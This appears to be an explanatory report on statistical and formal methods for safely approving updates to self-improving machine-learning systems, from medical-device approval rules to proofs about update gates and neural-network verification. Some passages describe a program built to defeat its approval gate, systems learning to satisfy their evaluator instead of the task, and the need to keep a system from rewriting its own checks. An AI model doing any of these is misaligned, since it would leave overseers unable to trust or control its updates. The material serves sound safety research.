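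The researchers assumed that a physician had set a range for each number, and the calculator drew new values from those ranges every simulated day. The algorithm then chose among 27 narrower ranges, subject to 95 per cent confidence that low blood sugar would not become more prevalent. Because there were so few candidates, it could test them all together without dividing the data, using stricter confidence limits to allow for the number of comparisons. These limits came from a t-test, which assumes that averages are roughly normally distributed, so the researchers call this version "quasi-Seldonian".

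In 200 trials on one simulated adult, the algorithm never made low blood sugar more prevalent. A similar algorithm without the constraint on low blood sugar often did, although its objective also penalised low blood sugar. The constrained algorithm sometimes found an acceptable change after a month of data and always found one after five months. Time spent with high blood sugar went up because the researchers had not constrained it. When they constrained that instead, the algorithm returned "no solution found" in every trial. This was the correct result, because they checked all 27 candidates and found that each would have either broken the constraint or lowered the expected reward.

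These results are good evidence that the safety test works, at least in simulation. But the constraint only compares the new settings with the old ones, so if the starting settings cause frequent low blood sugar, new settings can pass while still causing it often. The researchers used the same starting ranges for ten simulated adults, although the ranges were a poor choice for some of the adults. The method also needs data from varied settings, so the patient has to use some dangerous ones before the algorithm can recommend better ones. In this experiment, a physician's choice of range was the only limit on that risk.

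### Small declines that add up

Requiring an update to be better on every measure can block useful changes, such as one that finds more tumours but raises a few more false alarms. Medical researchers therefore often use non-inferiority tests to check whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. But if each new version only has to be nearly as good as the one before it, performance can decline without any version failing its test, a problem drug researchers call "bio-creep".

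*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated diagnostic software that updates itself under an automatic approval rule. The simulations measured sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it lost no more than 5 percentage points on either measure and gained on at least one.

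In one simulation, each proposed update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, alternating which one fell. Every proposal was acceptable compared with the version before it, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A rule that compared each proposal with the latest approved version approved about nine updates on average. Sensitivity fell from 78.8 per cent to 71.5 per cent, and specificity from 78.7 per cent to 71.9 per cent.

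Comparing every proposal with the original version limits this decline but allows later updates to undo earlier gains. In another simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. This rule approved more than 40 versions, and the software lost much of what it had gained. It ended with both measures at 74.9 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent under stricter rules.

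Feng and colleagues' main remedy is to compare each proposal with every version approved so far, while limiting the expected number of bad approvals over a period. In the simulation of steady decline, this rule approved only about one update and kept both measures within about a point of their starting values.

The extra caution is a disadvantage when a developer's proposals are good. In a simulation where the developer kept retraining on more data, sensitivity averaged 92.2 per cent over the whole period when every update was approved, and 82.5 per cent under the strict rule. Both ended at about 95 per cent, so the strict rule mainly delayed the benefit. That delay is also a safety problem for patients whose illness the software misses in the meantime. Feng and colleagues found that their rules could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the improvement. They suggest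 that human experts might do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

### From Gödel machines to statistical certificates

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a scheme for safe self-improvement that relies on proofs instead of tests. His Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements. It makes a change only after formally proving that the change is more useful than carrying on as before, which includes continuing to search for something better. The proof can account for uncertainty about the world, but it needs a mathematical model of that uncertainty. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the practical difficulty is obtaining such a model and proof for a complex learning system.

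Statistical guarantees replace a proof that an update is an improvement with a statistical certificate. The developer fixes a score and a source of test cases, and the system's utility is its average score on cases from that source. Any method may propose a candidate update. The candidate is then frozen, and an acceptance test compares it with the current version on fresh cases that played no part in choosing it. The certificate must ensure that a candidate no better than the current version has at most a stated chance, α, of passing.

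One kind of certificate works like a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of money and stakes a fifth of the current total on the candidate in every case. The total grows by a fifth when only the candidate gets the case right, shrinks by a fifth when only the current version does, and otherwise stays the same. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the expected total never rises above one unit, and the chance that the total ever reaches 1/α units is at most α. For an α of 2.5 per cent, the gate installs the candidate when the total reaches 40 units, which takes 21 wins if there are no losses. The tester may check the total after every case and stop as soon as it is high enough, whereas stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary significance test.

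A limit on each test is not enough if the system proposes many updates. Twenty independent tests of useless candidates, each with a 5 per cent chance of error, have a 64 per cent chance of passing at least one. Wu and colleagues therefore give the system a single error budget, δ, for its whole life. One way to divide it gives test number k the allowance

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

With a budget of 5 per cent, the first test gets 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 per cent and the tenth 0.045 per cent. The allowances never add up to more than 5 per cent, however many tests there are, and failed tests use up their allowance too.

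The theorem is that the probability of ever installing an update that is not an improvement is at most δ. For each test, the probability that the candidate is no better and still passes is at most that test's allowance. The probability that this ever happens is therefore at most the sum of the allowances, which is at most δ. The bound holds even if the tests are dependent and earlier results influence later proposals. If the score and the source of cases stay the same, then with probability at least 1 − δ the system's utility never falls.

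A gate that rejects every update also satisfies this theorem, so the theorem does not guarantee progress. The guarantee holds only if the system cannot alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget. A statistical Gödel machine therefore must not rewrite its own checking procedure, which Schmidhuber's machine could in principle do. Impossibility theorems further limit what an automatic gate can guarantee over an unlimited series of updates.

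### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues' main experiment used a small numerical task in which they could calculate the true effect of every update. The system estimated the areas under 36 curves, and each update changed how finely it divided each curve. The system's utility was the share of the 36 estimates within a set tolerance. For each of two tolerances, they ran 2,000 trajectories of 40 proposed updates each.

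The study compared several gates, or rules for deciding whether to install an update. "Screening only" installed a candidate if it did better on eight paired comparisons. "Separate tests" added a confirmation test with a 5 per cent error limit each time, while "shared budget" spread a single 5 per cent error limit over all the tests.

| Tolerance | Gate | Trajectories with a non-improving update | Final success rate | Comparisons per trajectory |
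|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| 0.001 | Separate tests | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | Shared budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| 0.001 | Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | Screening only | 0% | 60.96% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | Separate tests | 0% | 60.96% | 859 |
| 0.0001 | Shared budget | 0% | 60.96% | 1,021 |
| 0.0001 | Reject everything | 0% | 33.33% | 0 |

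At the looser tolerance, screening alone installed a non-improving update in 76.5 per cent of trajectories, and all of those trajectories included an update that made the system worse. Its final success rate was still less than two percentage points below those of the two gates that added confirmation tests. A developer who looked only at the final success rate could easily miss that the system had become worse along the way, which matters if people were relying on it at the time.

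The table supports confirmation on fresh data but gives no reason to prefer the shared budget over separate tests. Neither method produced errors in 2,000 trajectories, and separate tests used slightly fewer comparisons. At the stricter tolerance, screening alone did as well as either method.

The shared budget did reduce errors in a second, more artificial experiment, where some candidates were useful, some harmful and some had no effect. It approved non-improving updates in 0.15 to 0.20 per cent of trajectories, compared with 3.35 to 3.95 per cent for separate tests. Nearly all the errors it prevented were updates with no effect. Harmful updates were extremely rare under both gates, so the lifetime guarantee prevented very little harm. When the largest available gains were small, it also reduced the number of useful updates approved per trajectory by about three-quarters, from about 1.3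 with separate tests to about 0.3.

Wu and colleagues also tested the gate on an image classifier, with 25,000 paired comparisons for each of two updates. In the first test, only the candidate was right in 3,941 cases and only the current version in 954, so the gate installed the candidate. The next candidate had gained 0.43 percentage points on the development data, but in the confirmation test only the candidate was right in 401 cases and only the current version in 405, so the gate kept the current version. This shows that the procedure can run on a real network, but two decisions are too few to measure how often it makes mistakes.

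### How much evidence an update needs

Small improvements need a lot of evidence. If the candidate's true gain is μ, Wu and colleagues show that a simple test with a fixed number of cases will approve it with probability at least 1 − β if the number of paired comparisons is more than

n = (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

For a gain of 0.1 percentage points (μ = 0.001), a 5 per cent error limit and an 80 per cent chance of approval, the two square roots are about 1.73 and 1.27, and the square of their sum is about 9. Multiplying this by two million gives about 18 million comparisons. A gain of 0.01 percentage points would need 1.8 billion, because the number of comparisons is inversely proportional to the square of the gain.

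The number of comparisons needed rises more gradually under the shared budget. The 0.1-point gain needs about 33 million comparisons with the tenth test's allowance and about 40 million with the fortieth's.

These numbers are enough for that test, but other tests may need far fewer. The formula allows for the two versions disagreeing on nearly every case, whereas successive versions usually agree on most. Suppose they differ on only 1 per cent of cases, with the candidate right in 0.55 per cent and the current version right in 0.45 per cent. A test that counts only the disagreements, as in the image experiment, would need roughly 62,000 comparisons for the same gain. A company with a large stock of labelled cases can manage that for every update, but it is much harder if each comparison requires a patient's eventual diagnosis or a complete training run. In 30 paired training runs, Wu and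 colleagues report an average gain of 2.2 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit 66 points below zero.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A certificate applies to the conditions its test cases came from, so an approved update may no longer be an improvement if those conditions change. Feng and colleagues simulated this by letting the ranking of versions change over time, so that a version that was worse on average could look better when tested. Under their strict approval rule, sensitivity ended at 63.3 per cent, whereas keeping the original version would have given 77.3 per cent. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that the earlier error control holds only if the data are independent and come from the same distribution throughout. Wu and colleagues add that starting a new error budget for each period does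 not solve the problem, because the evidence still has to represent the new conditions.

A certificate for average performance doesn't show how a system performs in rare conditions, as in the example of the 5 per cent limit. The remedy is to test each condition separately. Seldonian algorithms can already do something similar for groups of people. In an experiment with records of 43,303 Brazilian students, ordinary algorithms overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, with a gap of about 0.3 grade points. The Seldonian versions kept the expected gap within 0.05 points, with approximately 95 per cent probability, because the user had instructed them to control it.

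A minimum performance standard also needs its own test, and the statistics are no harder than those for testing an improvement. In high-confidence policy improvement, the user can set the lower bound to a fixed standard instead of the old policy's performance, although the bound still applies to average performance. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes a way to check before release, with a stated confidence, whether a candidate policy's expected costs are below set thresholds.

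In the invented example, the missing test would need only 260 cases from the rare condition, and the tester could reject the update if more than seven fail. A version that fails 5 per cent of the time would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the updated version, which fails 10 per cent of the time, would almost never pass. The old version, which fails 2 per cent of the time, would have about an 85 per cent chance. But if the standard covered twenty such conditions, a version that failed 2 per cent of the time in each would have only about a 4 per cent chance of passing all twenty tests. To approve good updates reliably, the tester would need more cases from every condition, and someone would have to list the conditions in advance.

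A stricter limit also requires more testing. If the limit in the rare condition were one failure in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 cases from that condition without a failure. Because the condition makes up only 1 per cent of use, collecting those cases from ordinary operation would take about 3 million uses, and the tester would have to start again with each update. Engineers can avoid some of this repetition if they can prove in advance that every parameter setting in a given region meets the limit.

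## Proofs that automatic approval of updates has limits

An ideal update gate would install every improvement and nothing else. Statistical gates fall short because they occasionally make mistakes and reject many good updates for lack of evidence. Recent proofs show that some limits would remain however well the gate was engineered, at least under the proofs' assumptions.

### A program that is good only if the gate rejects it

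In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no gate can be both sound and complete for every possible pair of current system and proposed replacement. They treat both systems and the gate as computer programs, and require the gate to always finish and give an answer. A sound gate accepts only improvements, and a complete gate accepts all of them.

The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current program, p, outputs 0 and so scores 0. The candidate, q, works as follows:

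1. Run the gate on the pair (p, q).
2. If the gate accepts q, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, output 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is not an improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete. The gate always accepts or rejects q, so it cannot be both sound and complete.

The program q can run the gate on itself without circularity because Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that such a program exists. The argument also works for more realistic scores, such as a driving policy's average reward, as long as the score depends on what a program does rather than how it is written, and some program scores higher than another.

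Much of this was already known from Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no procedure that always finishes can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Scoring higher than p and meeting the minimum standard are both such properties. Moser and colleagues remark that their theorem about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's. Their proof adds an explicit program that defeats the gate. This program is a formal version of a familiar problem, in which a system learns to satisfy its evaluator instead of doing its task well.

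They also prove that if the gate only has to find one improvement in any list that contains one, rather than judge every candidate, it will still fail on some lists. This holds even if the gate can read the code that generates the list.

Randomness does not help either. If a gate tossed coins and was wrong at most a third of the time, another program could work through every possible sequence of tosses, take the more likely answer, and never be wrong, which the theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists, and a system that sees which updates the gate accepts may learn to predict its decisions.

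### Tests with a time limit

The proof depends on programs that can run for any length of time. Suppose instead that the gate allows each candidate T steps to answer, counts anything slower as a failure, and considers at most B candidates. If it also limits the time for generating each candidate, it can run them all and return the first that beats the current program. This procedure always finishes and judges the time-limited score correctly. The self-referential program is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it would run out of time and score 0.

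Many safety-critical tasks have a time limit, as in Pai's braking example, where a late warning is a failure. An ordinary image network does the same amount of calculation for every image, so it always finishes. The number of possible images is finite, so someone could in principle check them all. But a colour image with a million pixels and 256 levels for each of three colours can take about 10^7,200,000 different values, so checking them all is impossible in practice because of their number, not because of Rice's theorem.

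Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to extend the impossibility claim to finite hardware. According to that theorem, no algorithm can decide for every statement of first-order logic whether it holds in all finite structures. The result therefore concerns the class of all finite hardware configurations, and it doesn't rule out certifying a single one, which is all a regulator has to do for a braking computer.

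People have read too much into such proofs before. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that many popular summaries presented an earlier computability proof as showing that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. If that were true, much of the work on formal verification would be futile.

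### A rising score and falling performance

A limited test may leave out some of what matters. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the measured score and lower the true one. Suppose a test of ten tasks counts only answers that arrive in time, while the true score also counts late ones. The original version solves all ten tasks, but too slowly for the test. Each update makes the system fast enough on one task but unable to solve another.

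| Version | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved late | Not solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate makes no mistakes by its own measure, and the updates don't have to refer to themselves or contain information about the gate. Moser and colleagues suggest retesting occasionally with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

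This decline does no harm where late answers are worthless, as with a brake warning. But performance can also decline on anything else the test leaves out, such as images taken at night. A longer time limit would not reveal that decline, so someone would have to notice what the test omits.

### Gates that sort changes into safe and unsafe

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses probability theory to derive a different limit. The gate is a classifier that labels each proposed change safe or unsafe based on a summary of it, such as a few measurements. Let δₙ be the chance that the classifier accepts the nth proposal if the proposal is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the chance that the classifier accepts it if it is safe.

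Scrivens wants the values of δₙ to have a finite total over an endless series of proposals. Otherwise, if unsafe proposals kept coming, the gate would almost certainly accept one eventually. The values of TPRₙ should have an infinite total, so that the system never stops changing. The difficulty is that safe and unsafe changes overlap. If every summary that a safe change can produce could also come from an unsafe one, the gate cannot accept any safe changes without risking some unsafe ones. The trade-off is

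TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β

where β is between 0 and 1, and C depends on β and on how much the two kinds of change overlap. Suppose δₙ shrinks at least as fast as a power law, c/nᵖ with p greater than 1. The limit on TPRₙ then shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(pβ). If the overlap meets a mild technical condition, β can be close enough to 1 for pβ to be greater than 1 as well. The acceptance rates for safe changes then also have a finite total, and the system eventually all but stops changing.

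When the risks of a million proposals can add up to at most 1, the best plan is to allow a one-in-a-million risk for each. If the measurements for safe and unsafe changes follow normal distributions one standard deviation apart, the best possible classifier would accept about 87 of the million proposals if all of them were safe. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a gate that uses proofs, assuming that the gate accepts half of all safe changes. Both figures include safe changes that don't improve the system, and both would be lower if some of the proposals were unsafe.

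The figure of 87 depends heavily on how well the measurements separate the two groups. Scrivens's formula gives about 2,900 when the separation is two standard deviations, 40,000 at three and 600,000 at five, which is more than the proof-based gate achieves. In Scrivens's own robot simulations, the separation was below 0.1, for which the formula gives fewer than two. A developer who wants a better gate should therefore look for better measurements first.

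Scrivens lists several exceptions. The asymptotic theorem does not cover some schedules in which risk shrinks more slowly but still adds up to a finite total, such as 1/(n ln² n), although the limit for a finite number of proposals still applies. Neither result applies if the summaries separate safe from unsafe changes perfectly. They may not apply if the parameters can take only discrete values, or if developers restrict changes in advance to a region they know to be safe. For a series of about 100 proposals, a classifier may be good enough.

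The results also assume that the gate never gets better at telling safe changes from unsafe ones, but a gate can improve by testing later candidates on more cases. The lifetime error budget in *Statistical Gödel Machines* follows a power law with p = 2, but the number of cases needed to detect a given gain grows only logarithmically with the number of tests. Such a gate can keep its total risk bounded and still accept good updates at a steady rate, as long as it does the extra testing.

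### Escaping the limit with a proof

The proof-based gate starts from a controller known to be safe in a list of scenarios, with a margin m. For a robot, m could be the closest it comes to any obstacle. Let L be a limit on how far the robot's path can shift for each unit of change in the controller's parameters. Any change smaller than r = m/L then keeps the robot clear of the obstacles, so the gate accepts only changes smaller than r. If m and L are correct, it never accepts a change that is unsafe in those scenarios.

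Scrivens presents this as a basic difference between classification and verification, but the two gates have different information. The classifier in the theorem uses a summary, while the verifier uses every parameter. "Accept if the change is smaller than r" also sorts changes into two groups. The theorem doesn't apply to this rule because every change within that distance is safe, so safe and unsafe changes do not overlap there. The verifier's advantage comes from knowing a region that contains only safe changes.

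The gate could keep accepting changes indefinitely, but every accepted version would stay within a distance r of the original. To go further, developers must verify a new starting point and calculate a new radius, which takes much more work than measuring a change.

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested both approaches on a simulated robot controller with 240 parameters. All eighteen classifiers failed to meet the two conditions, while the verifier accepted all 500 changes it was given, none of them unsafe. But the classifiers' task was much harder, because their changes were about 30 times larger and only about 19 per cent were safe. These larger changes were typically about 21 times the verifier's radius, so the verifier would have rejected nearly all of them. On the small changes, a gate that accepted everything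 would have achieved the same result as the verifier.

Scrivens also estimated L in this test by sampling and added a safety factor. For another controller of the same size, a provable value of L gave a radius about twelve times smaller than an estimated value did. For a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, Scrivens had only estimates of L, so the guarantee holds only if those estimates are high enough.

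Nobody appears to have published a criticism or an independent replication of either preprint. The weaknesses in the experiments weaken the claim that verifiers do far better in practice, but they do not affect the inequality, which Scrivens acknowledges is a standard result.

### A limit on complexity

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* whether a system that keeps changing itself can still learn reliably from limited data. Learning is reliable in their sense if a number of examples fixed in advance, whatever their source, is enough to bring the system close to the best rule available to it with high probability.

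This depends on the capacity of the set of rules, measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. In the paper's example, a learner sorts points on a line by whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each point. With polynomials of degree 9, it can match any labels on ten points, even random ones, so a perfect score on ten examples is no evidence about the eleventh. If the learner raises the degree whenever that improves its score on the data it has, its capacity grows without limit even though every change looks like progress.

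There is a proof that reliable learning survives self-modification if and only if all the rules the system could ever reach, taken together, have a finite capacity. Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough, because a version with a single fixed rule has a capacity of zero, but infinitely many such versions could together match any labels.

This is a worst-case guarantee, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks often learn far better than such theory predicts. Any system with a fixed amount of memory meets the condition. For example, a network with a billion 16-bit parameters has a VC dimension of at most 16 billion, but a limit that high has little practical use.

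Their remedy is a two-gate rule, with both gates fixed before the system sees the validation data (cases kept separate from training). The capacity gate requires every new version to stay within a chosen family of rules whose VC dimension is at most K. The validation gate requires the measured error to fall by at least

2ε + τ

where ε is the largest gap between measured and true error that any rule in the family is likely to show, and τ is the improvement the developer wants. The measured error could be too low by ε for the new version and too high by ε for the old one. A measured fall of 2ε + τ therefore means a true fall of at least τ. If ε is 1 percentage point and τ is half a point, the measured error has to fall by 2.5 points.

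Because ε covers every rule in the family at once, the system can reuse the same validation data for any number of updates, whereas Wu and colleagues' gate needs fresh cases. But ε is roughly √(K/n) with n validation cases, so reducing it to 1 point when K is 1,000 takes about ten million cases. The required improvement also limits how many updates the gate can accept. If the error starts at 12 per cent and no rule in the family can get it below 4 per cent, a required improvement of half a point allows at most 16 updates.

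Like Wu and colleagues' certificate, the guarantee covers only average error on cases from an unchanging source, and it holds only while the system cannot weaken the check that approves its updates.

### What the proofs leave possible

Moser and colleagues' theorem rules out a gate that is both sound and complete, but a gate can protect a minimum performance standard without being complete. A gate that rejects every update is sound, and so is one that accepts an update only with a proof that the update is an improvement, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. The proof-based gate will miss infinitely many real improvements, because showing that the current program scores 0 may require a proof that it never stops, and no sound proof system contains all such proofs. Missing improvements slows progress, which can itself be a safety problem, as with the strict approval rules that Feng and colleagues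 simulated.

Wang and colleagues' method can also be adapted to test each version against the standard itself. The gate would accept a version only if its measured error plus ε was below the limit. With high probability, every accepted version would meet the limit on average, as long as the source of cases stayed the same. This would be impractical for strict limits, because an ε of one in 10,000 requires about 100 billion cases by the same rough formula. Sharper bounds for rules that make almost no errors would reduce that number.

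The proofs therefore rule out an automatic gate that correctly judges every update to every possible system indefinitely. A guarantee is still possible for one system of fixed size, with a fixed test and stated conditions. That guarantee is only as reliable as its test, and none of the proofs shows how to tell whether a test has left something out.

### Whether human reviewers escape the limits

Moser and colleagues point out that their theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a program that always finishes with an answer. They see this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automatic loop. But this does not show that a person can make the decisions that no program can make. Suppose an update is safe only if one of its routines never stops, and that routine stops only if it finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two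 primes. To approve the update, a reviewer would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to prove for more than 250 years. And if the reviewer follows a fixed checklist that a program could also carry out, the theorems apply to that checklist.

Scrivens's inequality applies to people more directly, because it covers any way of accepting or rejecting changes based on given information. A reviewer who sees only the classifier's summary faces the same trade-off between accepting unsafe changes and rejecting safe ones. An engineer who keeps choosing the version that scores best on the same validation data while adding new kinds of model runs the same risk as an automatic system.

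People can do better than the gate when they have information that it doesn't use. An engineer may hear that a supplier has changed the camera lens, or read an accident report about a situation the test didn't cover, and hold back the update until someone has tested for it. A reviewer who sees only the gate's test results has no such advantage.

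## Formal verification and run-time safeguards

A gate that relies on proofs needs a starting version already proved safe. Formal verification can supply that proof for a neural network. The engineer specifies the network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have, and the proof establishes that the property holds for every input in the set, including untested ones. A proof can therefore help show that a network meets standards that would take thousands of years to confirm by testing.

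### Bounding a small network by hand

Consider a network that sets a robot's speed from x, its distance from a wall, where x lies between 0 and 1 metre. The network has two neurons, a and b, each of which replaces a negative result with zero:

a = max(0, 2x)

b = max(0, 2x − 1)

speed = a − b

The speed must never exceed 1.5 metres per second. Interval bound propagation checks this by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If x is between 0 and 1, then a is between 0 and 2, and b is between 0 and 1. The speed is highest when a is largest and b is smallest, so it is at most 2 − 0 = 2 metres per second. This bound is above the limit, so the method has not yet proved that the speed stays within it.

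The network does obey the limit. Its speed rises to 1 metre per second at half a metre from the wall and stays there. The bound is too high because interval bound propagation treats a and b as if they could vary separately, but a reaches 2 only when x is 1, and b is then also 1.

A verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the inputs:

| Distance from the wall | Largest a | Smallest b | Bound on speed |
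|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 m | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 m | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 to 1 m | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The three ranges cover every distance, so three short calculations prove the limit for infinitely many inputs.

Better verifiers track how each neuron depends on the input. Beyond half a metre, both neurons are active and the speed is 2x − (2x − 1), which is exactly 1. A complete solver extends this idea to the whole network by considering every combination of active and inactive neurons. In each combination, the network reduces to a linear formula that standard methods can check exactly. With enough time, the solver always finds either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property.

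However, 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Practical solvers therefore rely on branch and bound, which uses bounds to rule out large groups of combinations at once and splits only the cases that remain.

### Collision avoidance for aircraft

The best-known test of these methods is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers, takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks, one of which rules out the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

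In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked the properties with Reluplex, a complete solver that splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. Tools have since improved considerably. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 queries about the same networks, and three of the thirteen tools answered all of them. The property held in 139 queries and failed in 47. A failure is useful because it gives engineers a specific situation to investigate.

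Larger networks are harder to verify. On two image classifiers with 17 and 19 convolutional layers, the best tool answered 160 of 200 queries within 100 seconds each. The proposers had removed the queries that a basic method could answer, so the tools would do better on a typical selection. The competition also included a network with 138 million parameters, but some of its queries allowed only a single pixel to change. The proposers cut the transformers, the type of network used in chatbots, down to two or three layers, and these models classified only about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

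Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. One competition network sorted small photographs into ten categories. It classified 83.5 per cent correctly, but a verifier could prove that the answer would stay correct for only 66 per cent when each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of the brightness scale. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent. Both networks fall far short of a safety standard that allows one error in 10,000.

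### Whether to trust the verifier

A verifier is a program, so it may contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues list incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools. The overall winner had one, and an unfinished new tool had 955. The second-place tool had none, although its makers describe it as "vibe-coded", which usually means an AI system wrote much of the code from a person's instructions.

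These counts may be too low, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They can generally detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Some benchmarks therefore contain problems with known answers. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Many verifiers model the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds every result. An output that is just within the limit in the proof may therefore exceed it when the network runs. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit, as long as they know how large the rounding errors can be.

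### Properties that nobody can write down

The robot's speed limit and the rule about approaching aircraft are easy to express as inequalities, but nobody has a formula that is true of every image of a pedestrian and false of every other image. Networks are trained to recognise pedestrians because no such formula exists. This specification gap limits what verification can do for perception, however fast the solvers become.

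Researchers usually prove a narrower property called local robustness. They take a photograph that a person has labelled and prove that small changes to its pixels don't change the network's answer. This protects against slight noise and some deliberate tampering. But a pedestrian in a different coat, or one step further to the left, changes many pixels by far more than 2/255. One competition benchmark covers camera movements, but only of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

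Another approach is to add a second network that generates the controller's input images. One benchmark uses a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Earlier work had joined this controller to an image generator, and the combined network takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then check ranges of these numbers instead of ranges of pixels. The proof covers every image the generator can produce within those ranges, but it doesn't cover sunlight reflecting off wet tarmac if the generator never produces such images.

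### Perception contracts

A perception contract limits how wrong the perception system may be, and the engineer proves that the rest of the system can tolerate errors of that size. This avoids having to define a pedestrian or a lane marking in pixels.

Suppose a car estimates its distance from the centre of its lane with a camera and a neural network. If the true offset is d metres and the error is e, the estimate is d + e. At each step, the controller moves the car back by half the estimated offset, so the new offset is

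d − (d + e)/2 = d/2 − e/2

The car is allowed to drift up to 0.5 metres to either side. If the error is also at most 0.5 metres, the new offset is at most 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 metres. A car that starts within this limit therefore stays within it at every step. If the error could reach 0.6 metres, the offset could grow to 0.55 metres, and the proof would fail.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a contract more generally, as a map from each true state of the system to a set of readings. The set must contain the readings that the real perception system produces, at least in some stated part of its environment. The rest of the system must stay safe whichever reading in the set it receives. Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane.

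The proof is rigorous if the contract holds, but the evidence that the network satisfies the contract comes from tests. Testing the contract is easier than testing for crashes, because a tester can measure the error in every image instead of waiting for an accident. It still takes about 30,000 cases without a violation to show that the error exceeds 0.5 metres in fewer than one case in 10,000.

Contracts can also help engineers find the conditions in which a system is safe. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyses an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through a series of gates. The paper's algorithm uses the data and the safety requirement to work out where the system can operate safely. It can also find conditions that may make the system unsafe, such as a low sun. An aircraft can calculate the sun's position from the time and its location, and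 so avoid landing by camera when the sun is too low, although a dirty lens would be harder to detect.

A controller can also use a contract while it runs. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes a model that uses each reading to estimate the possible error, so that the controller can compensate. If the error in the lane example is at most 0.2 metres, a reading of 0.1 metres means that the true offset is between −0.1 and 0.3 metres. A cautious controller would choose an action that is safe across that whole range. The model is itself learned from data, so engineers need evidence that its estimates hold in new conditions.

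### Proofs that survive an update

A proof about a network normally covers one set of parameters, so it no longer applies after the network is retrained. Developers can avoid repeating the proof after each update by proving the property for a region of parameter values and keeping the network inside that region.

The robot's network shows how this works. Its speed is really p·a − q·b, where p and q are parameters that both happen to equal 1. Suppose learning may move each of them by up to s. The worst case is one metre from the wall, where a is 2 and b is 1, and the speed is at most

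2(1 + s) − (1 − s) = 1 + 3s

This stays within 1.5 metres per second if s is at most 1/6, so the learning algorithm can set p and q to any values between about 0.83 and 1.17. If an update would set p to 1.4 and q to 0.9, the robot would reach 1.9 metres per second. A projection step moves p back to 1.17, the nearest permitted value, and leaves q unchanged, which lowers the top speed to about 1.43 metres per second.

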